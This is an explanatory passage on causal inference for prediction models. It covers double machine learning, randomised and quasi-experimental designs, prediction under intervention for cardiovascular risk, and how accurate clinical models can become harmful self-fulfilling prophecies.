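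The method has two safeguards against the kind of error that affected the boosted trees. Its formula makes the error in the estimated effect depend roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so modest errors in each change the estimate little. It also uses *cross-fitting*, in which each customer's predictions come from models fitted to other customers. Otherwise, a flexible model could partly memorise a customer's outcome and leave too little of it unexplained for step 3.

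Dillon and colleagues controlled for the seven other features and found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (*p* = 0.85). If advertising had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. The result agrees with the simulation, but with real customers a large *p*-value would not prove that the effect was zero. The confidence interval would matter more, especially when advertising varies so little independently of the other features.

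The user still has to choose what to control for. Dillon and colleagues advise including a feature when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can make an effect appear where there is none, while including a mediator usually just hides part of a real effect. Their advice doesn't account for colliders, which can distort the estimate if included in step 1, as hospital admission did in the simulated kidney hospital.

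For the discount, the same three steps give a large negative effect, although the true effect is small and positive. The seven recorded features can't fully predict who needs the product, but sales staff have some idea from talking to customers. The part of the discount that these features don't predict therefore still reflects the staff's judgement of who was about to leave. The program runs normally and returns a slope, as it did for advertising.

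### When only an experiment will do

If the company could measure need, or something close to it, it could add that to the confounders and repeat the analysis. If it can't, it has to break the link between need and discounts. The direct way is to assign discounts at random, so that customers with high and low need are equally likely to get a large one. This can be expensive. In the simulation, ten extra percentage points of discount raise the chance of renewal by less than one point, and detecting such a small difference would take tens of thousands of customers in each group.

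Partial randomness is sometimes enough to estimate a causal effect. A company that can't force customers to try a new function can suggest it by email to a random half of them, then estimate its effect from the difference in renewals between the halves. This is an instrumental variable analysis, and it assumes that the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the function. If a company introduces a change in one region before another, it can compare how renewals shift in each, assuming that they would otherwise have moved in parallel. A sharp eligibility cutoff, such as the creatinine threshold for dialysis, allows regression discontinuity.

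### Risk predictions as answers to what-if questions

Doctors give drugs to patients who are likely to fall ill. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) describes a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. Her blood pressure is now 120. PREDICT, a model fitted to the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders, puts her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15%. Changing the entry for the drugs to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

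Stopping the drugs because of this result would be dangerous. The model has no feature for an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, a condition that leads doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raises the risk. The rerun also keeps her blood pressure at 120, although it would probably rise without treatment. She and her doctor want to know her *potential risks*, which are her risk if she takes the drugs and her risk if she doesn't.

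Developers can't get these just by fitting the model to untreated people. That would again give an estimate of around 11%, because people without a prescription tend to be healthier in ways the model doesn't record. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 observational studies in the review included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main aim of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whom to start on it.

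A model that leaves out treatment estimates risk under the care patients happened to receive. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for statins that some people in its data started during follow-up. A low estimate might therefore mean that a person doesn't need a statin, or that similar people stayed well because they later took one. The asthma patients with pneumonia posed the same problem.

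Policymakers can also misread such models. An early study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million British adults found a lower death rate for smokers after adjusting for many features, including lung diseases that smoking causes. The study warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France still almost left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

### One patient, with and without treatment

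Methods for *prediction under intervention* estimate what would happen to people with given features if they all received a particular treatment:

P(*Y*=1 | do(treatment = *a*), *X* = *x*)

Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, built several such models from the British general practice records of four million people. They use the models to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for an example patient, Jane, who is 65 and considering drugs to lower her blood pressure. She has type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a body mass index of 30.

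| Model | Risk with the drugs | Risk without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Drug effect taken from trials | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| The same model after three months, with her blood pressure at 120 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Drug effect taken from trials, always using her untreated blood pressure | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, as PREDICT did. For the second row, Sperrin and colleagues fixed the effect of the drugs at a value from randomised trials and let the records determine everything else. The figures imply that treatment multiplies the hazard, which is the rate at which new disease appears, by about 0.72:

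risk with the drugs = 1 − (1 − 0.173)^0.72 = 0.128

Over ten years, the drugs would prevent cardiovascular disease in four or five out of 100 people like Jane.

In the third row, Jane has taken the drugs for three months and her blood pressure has fallen to 120. Both estimates drop because the model counts part of the benefit twice, once through the trial effect and again through the lower blood pressure that the drugs produced. A doctor who trusted the new 15.0% might tell her that stopping had become less risky. The last model avoids the double counting by still using her pre-treatment reading, so her estimates stay at 13.0% and 17.5%.

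Sperrin and colleagues also built a model that can compare several options. It gives Jane a risk of 16.9% if she carries on as she is. Drugs would lower this to 10.7% if they brought her blood pressure down to 120, or to 13.5% if they brought it down only to 130. Statins would lower it to 12.6%, and a diet that reduced her body mass index to 25 would lower it to 15.2%. These figures rest on published estimates of the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, unlike the similar-looking list that SCORE2 users can produce by editing a record. They also require more assumptions, including that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure, such as a pill and a diet, reduce risk equally through that effect.

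The evidence that these estimates are right is weaker than a dataset of four million people suggests. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so Sperrin and colleagues tested the models against outcomes they had adjusted using the trial effects. These tests can show whether the rest of the model fits, but not whether the trial effects apply to these patients. Another check used people who had kept to one course of treatment, reweighted to represent everyone. A small fraction of them received most of the weight, and the estimated treatment effects were the reverse of those found in trials, probably because of confounding that remained in the records.

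### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a hospital that skips all this and allocates a treatment using an ordinary, accurate prediction model. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It decides to keep treating those with the best chance of living another six months, reasoning that for them the side effects are worth it. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

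| Invented data | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients with slow-growing tumours | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| 500 patients with fast-growing tumours | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 100 deaths within six months. It also raises the model's AUROC, because the two groups now differ more than before. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

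A policy that helps patients can lower the AUROC of the model it relies on. Suppose that 500 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 500 have a 20% risk, and nobody receives treatment. Doctors then use a model to identify the higher-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.50 because both groups now have the same risk. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUROC would conclude that it had become useless and withdraw it.

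Calibration is more informative here. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in simple settings like this one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to anyone's outcome. Poor calibration can therefore indicate harm or success, so the hospital has to check whether patients did better or worse than predicted. It should also be careful about refitting the model to recent data, which is the usual remedy. A refitted model would accurately predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would make radiotherapy look even less worthwhile.

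The proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But doctors do use predicted outcomes to decide treatment, as the proof assumes. For example, they use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model that excludes stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO because few of them survive could prevent doctors from finding out when better equipment makes ECMO worthwhile for them.

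The best test is a trial that randomises doctors' access to the model, as the pneumonia researchers suggested in 1997. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers plan for this from the start, working backwards from the outcome they want to improve.

Non-causal prediction models are still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argue that other psychiatrists overstate the case when they claim that any such model "may be futile at best". These models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, which can help a clinic plan its care. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, suggests using them to decide how closely to monitor patients, but not to choose between therapies. Even a treatment decision may need only one of the two potential risks, with or without treatment.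 If Jane's risk without drugs were 1%, she could reasonably decline them without knowing exactly how well they work. But the 1% would have to be her risk without drugs, not her risk under current care.

### The objection that causal assumptions are untestable too

A sceptic can object that causal methods only replace one unproven assumption with another. The back-door criterion requires the records to contain every confounder. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020), which itself proposes a causal method, acknowledges that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the criterion.

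The objection is correct, but very little can be concluded without assumptions. In Gu and Lu's intensive care records, 253 of the 844 patients who received a vasopressor died, as did 586 of the other 4,874. If everyone had received the drug, between 253 and 5,127 patients could have died, depending on what would have happened to those who didn't get it. If nobody had received it, between 586 and 1,430 could have died. The records alone are therefore compatible with a drug that saves 21 patients in every 100 and with one that kills 79. Narrowing this range requires information or assumptions from outside the records.

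People who read SHAP values as causal effects make assumptions too, and stronger ones. They assume that the back-door criterion holds for every feature in the model at once, which is impossible if any feature affects another. They rarely state this assumption, and many don't realise they are making it. Someone using double machine learning has to assume this for only one feature and list the confounders. A sales manager who saw the list of confounders for discounts could point out that it left out the customer's need for the product.

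Researchers who state their assumptions can also test how much their results depend on them. Sperrin and colleagues repeated their tests with treatment effects that differed from those in their models, and with statins working partly through routes other than cholesterol, weight and blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind any what-if reading of a model, and to specify the treatment that each prediction assumes. They suggest adding such a description to TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI.

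When an assumption is stated, people can dispute it and look for evidence, though it can still be false, and a neat causal graph can make a guess look like knowledge. For example, Zhao and Hastie say that their assumption about Boston, that pollution affects none of the other features, rests on their own judgement. One of those features is the share of poorer residents, which pollution could well raise, since people who can afford to leave a polluted area may do so. In that case, the plot would miss part of the effect of pollution on house prices. Records of who moved in and out as pollution changed would help to test the assumption.
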